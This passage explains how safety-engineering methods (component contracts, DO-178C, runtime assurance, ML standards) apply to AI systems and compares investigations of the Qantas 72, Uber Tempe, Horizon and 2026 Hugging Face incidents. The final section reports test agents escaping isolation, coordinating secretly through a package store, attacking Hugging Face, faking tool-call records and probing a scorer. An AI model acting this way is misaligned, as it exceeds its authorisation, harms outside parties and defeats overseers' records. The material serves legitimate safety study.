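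Components that depend on each other need more care, because using each one's guarantee to prove the other's would be circular. For example, if the assessment model can send an invoice back for a second reading, each model's guarantee depends on the other's output. Engineers avoid the circularity by arguing one step at a time. If both components start correctly, and each keeps its guarantee at the next step as long as the other has kept its own so far, neither can be the first to break one. This argument works for safety properties but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two agents are each guaranteed to reply after the other has replied, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee.

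Language models seldom do anything *always*, but a version of the rule works with probabilities:

P(not G) ≤ P(not A) + P(not G | A)

If the extraction model gets 0.4% of totals wrong, and the assessment model fails on 0.3% of the files with correct totals, the pair fails on at most 0.7% of invoices. This limit doesn't require the two models' errors to be independent, unlike the calculation that multiplies the error rates of two redundant models. But the auditor must measure the 0.3% on files that this extraction model produces, because the assessment model may do better on tidy test files. Both rates are estimates from a sample of runs.

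An ordinary program can enforce a contract on every run, but often only a weak one. A format check can guarantee that the assessment model receives a total that is a positive number with two decimal places. It can't guarantee that the total is correct, since £4,800.00 and £48,000.00 both pass.

The company can strengthen A by checking other things that must be true if the total is right. If the extraction model also copies each line of the invoice, a program can add up the lines and compare the result with the total. This would catch an extra zero that appeared only in the total, but miss one that also appeared in a line. Comparing the total with the purchase order is a stronger check because it uses a number that the extraction model never handled.

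### What DO-178C demands of one component

The remaining premise is that each component meets its own contract. The main guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C, which has five levels. Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety, and Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them.

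Developers must link every requirement for the whole program to more detailed requirements, to the source code that implements them and to the tests that check them. A reviewer must also be able to trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

Testers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program their tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds every outcome of every decision. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the payment tool pays only if the total matches the purchase order and either the total is at most £10,000 or a manager has approved it. Four tests are enough:

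| Test | Total matches | At most £10,000 | Manager approved | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Made |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Made |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the total matches, tests 1 and 3 only in the size of the payment, and tests 3 and 4 only in the approval. In each pair, that one difference changes the result.

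Code the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. Full coverage doesn't prove the program is correct. If a programmer had typed £100,000 instead of £10,000, all four tests could still pass, provided the large payments in tests 3 and 4 were above £100,000.

The company could apply all this to the payment tool, the format check and any other ordinary code, but not usefully to the models. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Traceability also fails, because people can't interpret a network's weights and so can't link them to requirements. The few lines of code that multiply the weights may meet every objective, but that wouldn't show whether the model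 reads totals well, because the lines would be the same if it read them badly.

Even for ordinary software, meeting these objectives doesn't establish a particular failure rate, so confidence in the method depends heavily on the good record of software developed using it.

### Ariane 501

Good evidence about a component can stop applying when the component moves to a new system. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. Its inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement, ran software from the successful Ariane 4.

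According to the official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had left this conversion unprotected because the number could not become that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times faster, so the conversion failed. The calculation was part of an alignment routine that had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

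The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

The units were physically separate, so the failure spread through their intended connection. In terms of contracts, the component guaranteed correct data only if horizontal velocity stayed within Ariane 4's range, and Ariane 5 exceeded that range. The specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory before launch.

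In a 1997 article, Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that engineers would have seen the mismatch if the code had included a written contract. Ken Garlington, a software engineer, replied that a written assumption helps only if someone checks it against the new system, and that the project had skipped the tests that would have checked it. Both points would apply if the company in the invoice example reused its format check for German suppliers, who write 4.800 for four thousand eight hundred. A program written for British invoices would accept that as £4.80. An explicit rule about decimal points would help, but only if someone read it before the check was reused.

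Many of these assumptions are unknown for a language model, so nobody can write them down. The company may discover that the extraction model depends on a particular layout, currency or language only when it fails on a different one.

### Whether safety belongs to the parts

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that examining components separately cannot establish it. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the unfolding legs probably produced a signal that the software registered as a landing, causing it to shut down the engines too early. The legs normally produced such signals, and the software followed its written requirements, which did not account for them.

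Something similar could happen in the invoice system. A supplier sends a second copy of an unpaid invoice as a reminder. For each copy, the extraction model reads the total correctly, the assessment model matches it to the purchase order, and the payment tool pays the approved amount. The company pays twice even though every component has kept its contract.

The best reply is that analysis of the whole system can produce contracts for the parts. Once someone has thought of double payment, the company can require the payment tool to reject any invoice number it has already paid. Leveson's own method of hazard analysis similarly starts from the accidents to avoid and derives constraints on each part. Contracts then help enforce the results of the analysis, though they can't show that it was complete.

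Aviation practice supports Leveson's view of certification. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) observed that authorities certified an aircraft as a whole and had no established basis for certifying software components separately from their use in a particular aircraft. In his earlier report, he noted that mechanisms for tolerating faults across several processors seldom combine reliably. He saw the huge cost of systems integration as a symptom of how parts that work separately can fail to work together.

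The reply is stronger when people can foresee more of the hazards. A payment system can take only a few kinds of action, and accountants have long experience of how payments go wrong. An agent that can browse the web, write code and send messages can cause harm in many more ways, so contracts for its components are more likely to omit something important.

### Using components that nobody can inspect

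Safety engineers often have to use software whose development they know little about. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises a 2001 study for the UK Health and Safety Executive on how to do this. The paper's examples include operating systems, compilers and database engines. Such software is usually close to a black box and may have extra functions that could endanger the system around it.

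They recommend listing the component's dangerous failures while the design is still open, and choosing a defence against each. Most of these defences would also work for a language model:

| Defence | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|
| Partitioning | The extraction model has no access to the bank |
| Wrapper that restricts which features the system can use | The model can fill in four fields but cannot call tools |
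| Credibility check on results | The invoice lines must add up to the total |
| Diverse components | A different model also extracts the total |
| External interlock | The bank refuses payments above a limit |
| Watchdog that detects a program that has stopped responding | The system raises an alarm if no file arrives within a minute |

Diversity is the hardest of these to evaluate, because different language models often make the same mistakes. The others depend on ordinary software or on the bank.

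Bishop and colleagues applied their approach to DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on preventing dust explosions. It ran on Microsoft Windows and used commercial Prolog and C++ tools. The target allowed at most one dangerous result in 100 to 1,000 consultations. To support it, the developers used statistical tests, analysed the Prolog code and added a calculation method that reveals numerical errors. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successful tests. The listed defence against Windows failures was that users would notice a crash or a freeze. This defence works poorly for a language model, which can return a wrong total in an otherwise normal file.

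Service history is another source of evidence. Users find faults and developers fix them, so a widely used product can become more reliable. Bishop and colleagues use a theory that puts a lower bound on its mean time to failure. Suppose that a program starts with N faults and that developers remove each one the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at rate λ has probability e^(−λt) of still being there after a time t, so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is highest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). The total rate is therefore at most N/(et). If developers need d failures to diagnose and fix each fault, the bound on the mean time to failure (MTTF) becomes

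MTTF ≥ et / (Nd)

where e is about 2.718. With ten original faults, 1,000 years of combined use and immediate repairs, the mean time to failure is at least 272 years. If each fault causes five failures before developers fix it, the bound falls to 54 years.

An upgrade undoes much of this. If a new version adds five faults and has been used for one year, the bound is at most about six and a half months, however reliable the old version was. Bishop and colleagues conclude that a product whose functions keep changing does not become more reliable overall and may become less reliable.

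The argument fits language models badly because their mistakes aren't a fixed number of separate faults that developers can remove one by one, and retraining to correct one mistake may cause others. Providers also replace their models often. If the company keeps a frozen version, it avoids new mistakes but gets no repairs, so using it provides only an ordinary count of successes and failures.

Bishop and colleagues accept that black-box evidence is often enough, but they expect more rigorous evidence where failures are more dangerous. In the more dangerous cases, analysis of the source code may be essential, but a language model has no source code that describes how it reads an invoice.

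### Simplex and runtime assurance

Another approach makes safety independent of the component that nobody can verify. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the system most of the time. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision program switches to it before the complex one can cause harm. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a simpler backup based on the older 747's.

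Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. In a state x, the decision program allows the complex controller's command u only if the next state is also in R:

f(x, u) ∈ R

where f gives the next state. If the command fails this test, the simple controller takes over. When the system starts in R, every allowed command leaves it there, so a safe way out always exists. The argument requires no assumption about how the complex controller chooses its commands. That controller can be a neural network.

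Designs of this kind are called runtime assurance, and ASTM International has published a standard practice for them in aircraft, F3269. Some F-16 fighters carry a system that predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't react in time, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. It needs an accurate position, a map of the terrain and a model of the aircraft, but no model of the pilot's reasoning.

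The invoice system can fall back on holding the payment and referring it to a person. A late payment may annoy the supplier, but the company can usually recover from it. Testing whether a payment should be held is harder, because the decision program can check only recorded facts, such as whether the amount matches the purchase order, the bank account belongs to the supplier, and the company has already paid the invoice. The program can stop every payment that fails one of these checks, but some wrong payments may pass them all.

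Other AI systems may have no safe fallback. If an agent stops halfway through moving a database, the data may be in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. The decision program would then have to judge the whole operation before the agent begins. For a system that gives people written advice, the decision program would have to judge what the text means, which no simple program can do reliably.

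Frequent use of the fallback also makes a system less useful, just as FIDES's checks reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. If the invoice system referred a third of all payments to a person, it would be nearly as safe as the staff who reviewed them, but would save much less work.

### Standards for machine learning in cars

Standards bodies have started to write rules for neural networks in safety-critical systems. For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in fog.

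The document doesn't set detailed requirements for an acceptably safe network because, according to ISO, the applications are too varied and the technology is changing too quickly. Instead, developers must build an assurance argument for each project that links safety claims to evidence. The document covers safety requirements, training data, testing and the analysis of possible failures, and it calls for developers to re-evaluate the argument regularly after cars are on the road. One annex examines where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning, and another works through an example of Leveson's hazard analysis.

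ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that requires less agreement than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and by 7 October had registered a project for the first part of a successor. That part will define the successor's terms, a second will set general requirements for all AI methods, and later parts could cover particular methods. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a separate report on using the current specification. A working group began that report in June 2026.

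### Standards for machine learning in aircraft

Aviation still has no published equivalent. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing one, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. The draft described in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples before use and don't change afterwards. That edition applies up to Level C, which excludes the two most critical levels, and it leaves security and human factors for other work.

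The draft treats one or more models and the software that prepares their data as a single unit with its own requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must set quality criteria for the data, keep training and test data separate, and verify the trained model against its requirements. Developers must also check that the model still performs as expected after they move it from the training computers to the aircraft.

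The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A related report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, is targeted for June 2027.

Regulators disagree about what evidence matters most. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants "learning assurance", evidence that developers found and corrected errors in the learning process. It also asks for a measurable bound on how much worse a model may perform on new data. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft concentrates on the process instead of the finished model. It wants evidence about the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the training data covered the full range of valid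 inputs.

The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, who makes the decision. The function is at Level D, the lowest DO-178C level with any objectives. Level D does not require structural coverage, so this case avoids one of the main difficulties. Cofer, one of the three people who reported the agreement, works for Collins.

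EASA initially accepts no machine learning at the two most critical levels. EASA (2026) proposed a new edition of its guidance that would extend the scope to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no person present. The consultation ended on 12 August.

The language models in the invoice system would not fit the first edition of the aviation document. Developers train most such models to predict the next token in a vast body of text and then often use reinforcement learning. The company couldn't document training data it has never seen, and nobody can show that a data set covers every valid invoice the way it might cover every combination of altitude, weight and temperature. The same standards would be a much better fit for a small network that does one narrow task on a few measured inputs.

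### Which guarantees carry over

| Guarantee | Premise | Whether an AI system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in one component cannot corrupt another's memory or take its processing time | The kernel and hardware enforce correct boundaries | Yes, between components; no, between instructions and data in one prompt |
| A component receives only well-formed data | An ordinary program checks every hand-off | Yes, but well-formed data can be wrong |
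| Two components together deliver G | The first always delivers A, the second delivers G whenever it receives A, and nothing else interferes | Only where a program enforces A and G; otherwise at an estimated rate |
| A component has no unintended functions | Developers can trace its code to requirements, and the tests cover its structure | Yes for ordinary code; no for a neural network |
| A component works in a new system | The new system meets all the component's assumptions | Uncertain, because many of a model's assumptions are unknown |
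| Long service has made a component more reliable | Its functions stay the same, users notice failures, and developers fix the faults | Rarely |
| The system stays safe whatever its complex component does | A monitor can recognise danger in time, and a safe fallback exists | Yes for harms that a simple program can check, if stopping is safe |
| A neural network meets its safety requirements | It has a narrow task, documented training data and tests across its range of use | Possibly for small specialised networks; not for general language models |

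## What investigators recovered from records after real failures

After a serious failure, investigators have to work from whatever the system recorded. These records differed widely in four well-documented cases: an airliner that pitched down without a command from its pilots, a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, an accounting system whose errors helped to convict innocent people, and a group of AI agents that attacked another company.

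### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), a government body independent of airlines and manufacturers, investigated for more than three years.

The aircraft had three sensor units that measured its speed, altitude and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight recorder stored data from these units and the movements that the flight computers commanded. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that one unit began sending brief false values, called spikes, during cruise. Two minutes later, the flight computers reacted to spikes in the angle of attack by commanding the aircraft to pitch down. The other two units worked normally throughout, so investigators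 could identify the faulty one by comparing the three.

The harder question was why the computers had accepted the false values, since their designers had expected sensors to fail. The computers normally used the average of the first two units' angles and compared each with the middle value of all three. If one of the two differed too much, the computers did the following:

1. They ignored the current values and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
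2. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, they went back to the current values when the 1.2 seconds were over.

A single short spike therefore did no harm. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers included it in the average. The false angle was just over 50 degrees and the true one only a few degrees, so the average rose above 25 degrees. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. According to the report, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which the flaw led to a pitch-down command.

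Part of this account is inference. A flight recorder stores samples, so it can miss a short spike or the exact time between two spikes. The investigators worked out what must have happened by combining the samples with the computers' documented logic. They could do this because the logic was ordinary code that Airbus engineers could read.

Some of the false values matched a different quantity that the sensor unit was measuring at the time, such as the altitude. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had occasionally sent the value of one quantity under the label of another. Investigators considered software faults, hardware faults, electromagnetic interference and cosmic radiation, among other causes, but did not find enough evidence to establish what triggered the error. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* reports that the manufacturer's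 analysis of possible failures had not identified this one.

Airbus was still able to redesign the algorithm in the flight computers so that spikes with this timing would no longer cause a pitch-down. The new algorithm works regardless of what triggers the spikes, but only because two other units supply correct values. If all three units had the same fault at once, the computers would have no reliable values to compare.

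### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. One software module detected and classified objects, another predicted where they would go, and a third planned the car's movements. The system logged each module's output.

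The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the logs to reconstruct the last seconds. The sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) runs as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still | None |
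| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering no longer possible; braking suppressed |
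| 0.2 | – | – | Alarm sounds; car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when it first detected Herzberg and 39 when it hit her. The sensors therefore detected her in time, but the later stages did not use that detection.

Two pieces of ordinary program logic explain most of the delay. First, the prediction module stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. A few successive positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but her classification kept changing, so the system repeatedly treated her as a new object. Second, even when the classification stayed the same long enough to build up a history, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

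Second, the designers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision by braking within its limits. The design did not call for full braking in that case, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually.

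The NTSB could find both faults because the system recorded what its modules passed to each other. If a single neural network had turned sensor data directly into steering and braking, the log would have contained only a clear image of a pedestrian and a late response. The prediction module treated every object labeled "bicycle" in a fixed way, so investigators could see the label's effect from the code without knowing whether the label faithfully described what the classifier had computed. They could not tell from the record why the classifier kept changing its output. For that, they would have had to study the classifier itself.

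Uber corrected the system without such an explanation. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it removed the one-second delay. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told the NTSB its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's claim is about a replay of the accident, using software its engineers had changed with that accident in mind. It is reasonable evidence that the new software handles this case, but little evidence of how it handles other unusual road users.

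Much of the NTSB's explanation came from outside the software's records. Video from a camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards her phone for an extended period, according to the NTSB finding quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. The design depended on her as the fallback, in the terms of runtime assurance, but she was not ready to take over. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). A log of hand-offs between modules could not have revealed that decision.

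### The Post Office's Horizon system

Unlike the investigators in both accidents, the British Post Office did not treat its software as a possible source of error. Its supplier Fujitsu ran the accounting system, Horizon, for Post Office branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran many of the branches under contract, entered their sales and payments into Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's cash or stock, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted about 700 of them.

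The main record in these cases was the output of Horizon, the system in dispute. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the subpostmasters had little access to such evidence. They could see the shortfall on their screen but usually couldn't find out how Horizon had calculated it.

In 2019, after 555 claimants had sued the Post Office, the High Court held a trial on how reliable Horizon was. In his judgment of 16 December, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that defects in Horizon could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts, and had done so many times. He described the original version as "not remotely robust". The version that replaced it in 2010 was somewhat better but still had significant defects. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists the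 defects and the years in which they occurred.

One defect in the list is named after the Scottish town of Dalmellington. In 2015, a subpostmaster there recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash to her branch. The screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000. Fujitsu later found that similar errors had occurred at dozens of branches over about five years. Someone who looked only at the branch accounts would have seen four properly recorded deliveries and concluded that £24,000 was missing.

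The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In the original version of the system, an inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. The Post Office had denied for years that remote alteration was possible. The facts emerged partly because a former Fujitsu employee gave evidence about his work, after which Fujitsu's witnesses had to correct their statements.

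How often staff used this power remains uncertain because, until July 2015, the log for users with the highest level of access recorded when they logged on and off, but not what they did in between. Further analysis of the log could not fill that gap, just as it cannot check a rule when every log entry lacks the field the rule depends on.

The evidence of defects came mainly from other records. Fujitsu's engineers kept reports of individual faults and a list of known errors, and both sides' expert witnesses studied thousands of these documents. Fujitsu also held an archive of transaction data, which the Post Office could request when a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall but often didn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office therefore controlled the information that could have supported the subpostmasters in these disputes.

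The judgment was about the system in general and did not decide what had caused each claimant's losses. A particular shortfall could have come from a defect, a mistake at the counter or a theft, and the surviving data will not always show which. In 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute instead of having the courts consider each one.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

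In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program using one specified weakness and bring back a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had used only internally.

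OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' environments all used the same internal store of software packages. The agents discovered that they could leave text there for each other to read, and they used the store as a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A diagram of the intended data flow would have shown no connection between the agents' runs.

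The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, which included the agents' written reasoning. The message board had about 1.2 million entries because agents had split large files into many pieces. Much less evidence survived from an earlier message board because OpenAI replaced the package store on 6 July in response to a security problem, which erased everything the agents had written there.

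### Conclusions from actions and conclusions from reasoning

The report's findings do not all rest on the same kind of evidence:

| Finding | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Actions: stored messages and the steps that wrote them | Agents also used other channels |
| About 700 joined the attack | Actions in the transcripts | A language model did the sorting |
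| At least 96 transcripts contain faked tool calls | Actions and their recorded results | Subtler fakes could escape notice |
| No agent tried to alert a person | Absence of any such action | Some activity is missing from the transcripts |
| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Written reasoning | Systematic checks covered only 10 to 30 transcripts |
| Most joined mainly to learn how their work would be scored | Written reasoning of 100 agents | The researchers did not check the sorting carefully |
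| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | Little sign of it in the reasoning | Agents may not write down every intention |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. This revised an earlier account by Fortune (2026), which had reported in July that the models were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The researchers had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and identify each agent's main motive. For about 60 agents it was information about the scorer, and for about 30 it was solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents mentioned both, with 97 expressing interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or transcripts. The two accounts therefore differ in emphasis, and the researchers say that the two motives were often hard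 to separate.

The agents' actions support the newer account. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal flags. Yet they kept working for days on ways to make a flag look honestly earned, and warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task. This makes sense if they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags that weren't honestly earned. They had taken this idea from a paper about the benchmark, but OpenAI's version didn't check transcripts, and the calculated flags would have passed.

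An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so it cannot establish motive alone, but there are some reasons to take it seriously here. A search of the transcripts found no agent planning to manipulate its own reasoning, although many planned to manipulate the record of their actions. Agents also wrote openly about breaking the rules. One noted: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is good evidence that information about the limit was available to that agent when it acted. Agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but this is weaker evidence that they weren't trying to, and a few actions suggest otherwise, such as giving malicious changes to Hugging Face's files harmless-sounding descriptions.

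Researchers might have tested the motive directly through replay, by restarting some agents just before they joined the attack, telling them that nobody would check how they had obtained their flags, and counting how many still joined. They could not do this with the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

### How far the agents' records could be trusted

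A transcript normally counts as strong evidence because software outside the agent writes it. In this incident, some agents found a way to interfere with the software that carried out their tool calls. The transcript would then show one command while the system ran another or returned a made-up result, so the condition of complete mediation did not hold for those calls. About 7% of the transcripts contain such entries. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the same transcripts showed the steps that prepared them, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden cases.

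The researchers' findings also depended on which transcripts they had. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. Later checks suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On a third visit, OpenAI gave them about 1,200 more, with some overlap, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The researchers discovered only then that agents had successfully faked tool calls.

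To estimate what was still missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript step that produced each one. They found the exact step for 93 and linked nearly all the others to a particular agent. They concluded that their data contained slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers estimated their times from moments when an agent had looked up the date. In a test on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time. But the test favoured stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The order of events far apart in time is therefore more reliable than the order of two messages a minute apart.

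No person could read all this material in the six days the researchers spent at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents they were investigating. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

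OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the period, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, including all but thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. Six closely match questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The researchers accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They say OpenAI answered their questions openly and provided more data when they asked. Even so, they could not check OpenAI's account of the incident, which they did not see before publication.

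A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. If so, the data needed to raise an alarm was available, but the test environment had no equivalent monitor acting on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of agents breaking out of their test environments. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

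A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the researchers do not know why. They also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that, by the company's own account, the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. Investigators cannot answer either question from records of what the agents did in July.

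### Comparing the four records

| Case | How complete the record was | Who made and held it | What still required an internal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas Flight 72 | Good, though sampled at intervals | A recorder separate from the faulty unit; a public investigator analysed it | What triggered the sensor fault |
| Tempe | Good between modules | Uber's own software; a public investigator analysed it | Why the classifications kept changing |
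| Horizon | Transactions recorded, sometimes wrongly; many staff actions missing | Fujitsu and the Post Office, which accused the users | How a particular false shortfall arose |
| Hugging Face | Slightly more than 90% of activity on the board | OpenAI, with some entries faked by agents | Why the models behaved this way |

Whether a record included the hand-off where things went wrong mattered more than how complete it was. The Qantas recorder stored only samples, but they included both the false values and the computers' response. Horizon stored an enormous number of transactions, but for years its logs did not show what the users with the most system access had changed.

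Independence had a larger effect on who could use the record. The ATSB and NTSB could require companies to hand over evidence, and neither had a stake in the outcome. Uber supplied its own data, but investigators could compare it with footage from the car's cameras, the damaged vehicle and the operator's phone records. The subpostmasters had no comparable source until the court ordered disclosure. The researchers at OpenAI were in between, with wide access but only by the company's permission.

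Whether investigators needed to explain what happened inside a component depended on where the repair had to be made. Airbus and Uber could correct ordinary code that received bad outputs from another component, so they did not have to know why those outputs were bad. OpenAI can do something similar by isolating its test environments better and monitoring them. But it also describes the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend. Records of messages and tool calls can show whether a retrained model behaves better in the tested cases, but not what has to change inside the model.

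These four cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often records are good enough to explain a failure. Public bodies investigate accidents that kill or injure people, and companies publish reports mainly when an incident is already public. Failures that left no usable trace seldom lead to a detailed report, which makes records look more useful than they usually are. But companies also fix many simple faults from their logs without telling anyone. Horizon could easily have been missing from the sample. If the 555 claimants had not found the money for a trial, the public record would have consisted largely of convictions, with no court finding that the software could be wrong.
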